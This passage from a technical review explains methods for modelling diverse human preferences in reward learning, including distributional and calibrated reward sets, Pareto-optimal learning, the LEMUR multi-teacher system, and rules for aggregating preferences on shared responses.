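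They then used the distributions to detect harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. A response that scores high on helpfulness but low on harmlessness should have a wide distribution, so ranking responses by a very low percentile should penalise it. The table compares this with ranking by the average, for models trained on both standards.

| Model and ranking rule | Harmful response ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
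|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking rule produced the improvement, cutting the categorical model's failures from 60 of the 187 pairs to 25. The distributions alone did not help, since both versions did worse than a single score when ranked by their averages.

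A rule based on the lowest percentile suits safety, where one serious objection may be reason enough to reject a response. It works less well for ordinary disagreements, because its choice can depend on which answer is valued at 0, and comparisons cannot show which zero point is right. In the Pell Grant example, suppose every student values the answer without the grant at 0. Mentioning the grant is then worth −1 to 80% of students and +20 to the rest. The 1st percentile is −1, so the rule leaves the grant out. If every student instead values the answer with the grant at 0, leaving it out is worth +1 to 80% and −20 to the rest, so the rule includes it, even though no student's preferences have changed.

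### Losing track of who holds which view

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) object that a separate distribution for each response does not record which scores belong to the same person. Suppose half the population values responses A and B at 1 and C at 0, while the other half values A and B at 0 and C at 1. All three responses then have the same distribution, half ones and half zeros. Delivering A and then B gives the first half both responses it values and the second half none, while delivering B and then C gives each half one response it values. The three distributions cannot distinguish these outcomes.

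They concede that this does not matter when a language model is judged on a single response, because the risk of a response depends only on its own distribution. That is true of measuring risk, but not of comparing two responses. In the example, everybody has a preference between A and C and nobody has one between A and B, even though all three have the same distribution. The objection is also more serious when an assistant serves the same person over many conversations.

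Pareto-optimal preference learning keeps a set of complete reward functions, each of which scores every response. It starts with random candidates and puts the recorded comparisons in a random order. It discards the candidates that contradict the first comparison, then those that contradict the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that every remaining candidate contradicts. New random orders give priority to different comparisons, so they select different candidates. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and repeats the process.

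In a simulation with two groups, the set contained a suitable reward function for each group, and a small sample of a group's choices was enough to identify it. On the jailbreak test, ranking by the set's average score put the harmful response first in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the single score. Ranking by the set's 10th-percentile score reduced this to 15.0%, close to the categorical model's 13.4%.

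The method needs no annotator identities, so it cannot guarantee that its reward functions match the preferences of real people. Without noise, each group's ideal policy is provably Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy satisfies all the same comparisons and more. But many other policies can also be Pareto-optimal, and one of them might satisfy some of one group's comparisons and some of another's, representing a combination of preferences that nobody has.

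### Matching the observed split

Halpern and colleagues train the pairwise-calibrated sets of reward functions introduced above. For each pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

A small set of reward functions can come close to perfect calibration. If a developer could draw k people at random and use their true reward functions with equal weights, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. This error is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would keep it to 0.01 or less, however large the population. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even when the developer knows every vote share exactly.

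In practice, the algorithm builds a set of reward models one at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later one learns from the errors that remain. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B and the first model ranks A higher, the set puts A's support at 100%. That is 20 percentage points too high, so the error pushes the next model towards B. The algorithm then readjusts all the weights.

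They trained eight Llama-3-8B reward models in this way on each of four datasets, three of which had human annotators. Sets of only two to four of these models usually had lower calibration error on new prompts than any single ranking could achieve. But a single Bradley-Terry model gives more than a ranking, and it can also predict an 80/20 split correctly through the difference between its two reward scores. The advantage of a set is that each model in it represents one coherent view, which a developer can use to train a separate language model.

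Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove outliers without losing too much calibration. Outliers are reward functions that disagree with people much more often than the best single function does. Removing them could exclude the preferences of a sincere minority. If 20% of people want the opposite of what everyone else wants, their reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while the majority's disagrees 20% of the time. A rule that removes functions with more than three times the lowest disagreement would remove the minority's function from a perfectly calibrated set.

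The set also provides no way to tell which member suits a particular user. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, writing one consensus answer, using the user's stated preferences to select a model, or choosing a model at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice reproduces the population's split but gives people their preferred answer less often. Among the hundred people, they get it 68% of the time on average (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% if everyone always gets A.

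### Never combining the rewards

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps each source of preferences entirely separate. It trains simulated robots using feedback from "teachers", programs that compare short clips of the robot's behaviour. Each teacher has its own reward model, which shares no parameters with the others. The system learns six policies (ways of controlling the robot) that weight the teachers differently, and each teacher can then choose the policy it prefers.

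In the running task MO-Cheetah, one teacher put more weight on speed and the other on saving energy. The researchers increased the conflict by changing these weights from 60/40 and 40/60 to 90/10 and 10/90. At every level, each teacher obtained over 90% of the return achieved by an otherwise identical system with access to the true rewards, where 0% is random behaviour. On MO-Hopper, another simulated robot, the figure was 81% to 87% at the ordinary level of conflict and 86% to 97% at a higher one.

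These figures measure whether each teacher can find a good policy among the six, not whether one policy satisfies both. Adikari and colleagues also scored the best compromise policy on MO-Cheetah, giving the worse-off teacher twice the weight of the other. LEMUR scored 4,886, while a method that pooled the teachers' feedback in one reward model scored 3,313.

Two simpler systems, one trained on a single pooled reward and the other on the average of the separate rewards, made almost no progress. Conflict between the teachers probably doesn't fully explain this, because averaging their 60/40 and 40/60 weights gives a 50/50 mix that should suit both fairly well. The simpler systems also trained only one policy each, whereas LEMUR trained six that learned from one another's experience. Removing that shared experience hurt LEMUR's performance more than any other change the researchers tested.

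LEMUR is a useful reference point for separate reward models, but it comes from robotics, and its scripted teachers each provide 3,900 comparisons by default. A test with human feedback used only two teachers, both of them authors. Each additional teacher also requires another reward model and more feedback.

### Who decides on a shared response?

If every user can receive a different response, a developer who knows their preferences never has to combine them. But some responses are shared, such as a public notice, a summary for a whole team or the default answer for someone the system knows nothing about. The developer then needs a rule, even if the reward model keeps every preference apart. For the hundred people choosing between A and B, three possible rules give these results:

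| Rule | Chance of A | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Everyone satisfied, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average satisfaction | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Random choice in proportion to support | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last rule would give the same 50% if the minority were a single person, so it can give a small group a lot of influence. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested several rules for combining groups' rewards when training a language model to answer questions. Each group scored the responses itself and sent only the rewards to a central server. The server took their minimum, maximum or average, or weighted each group according to how well the model had served it so far. These adaptive weights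 gave the fairest results while keeping alignment scores competitive. The developer still has to decide what counts as fair, which Adikari and colleagues explicitly leave open.

There is a good case for averaging, which counts everyone equally, needs no group labels and limits the power of small groups with extreme demands. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that people who did not know what position in society they would have should choose the option with the highest average utility. Averaging can also find compromises that are better than any group's first choice. Separating people's preferences has drawbacks too. Developers must collect more data about individuals, and Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

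But Harsanyi's argument is about average utility, whereas pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which ignores how much each person gains or loses. The weights in a pooled model also depend on who supplied the data, so the developer may never have chosen them. A developer can always average separate rewards, but generally can't recover them from the average. Keeping the rewards separate also lets the developer set the weights openly and change them later.

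The fairness of averaging also depends on whether the same people are always in the minority. If a different twenty people out of a hundred are in the minority on each question, always choosing the majority's answer satisfies each person about 80% of the time, but if the same twenty are in the minority every time, it never satisfies them. A developer can tell these cases apart only by keeping annotator identifiers.
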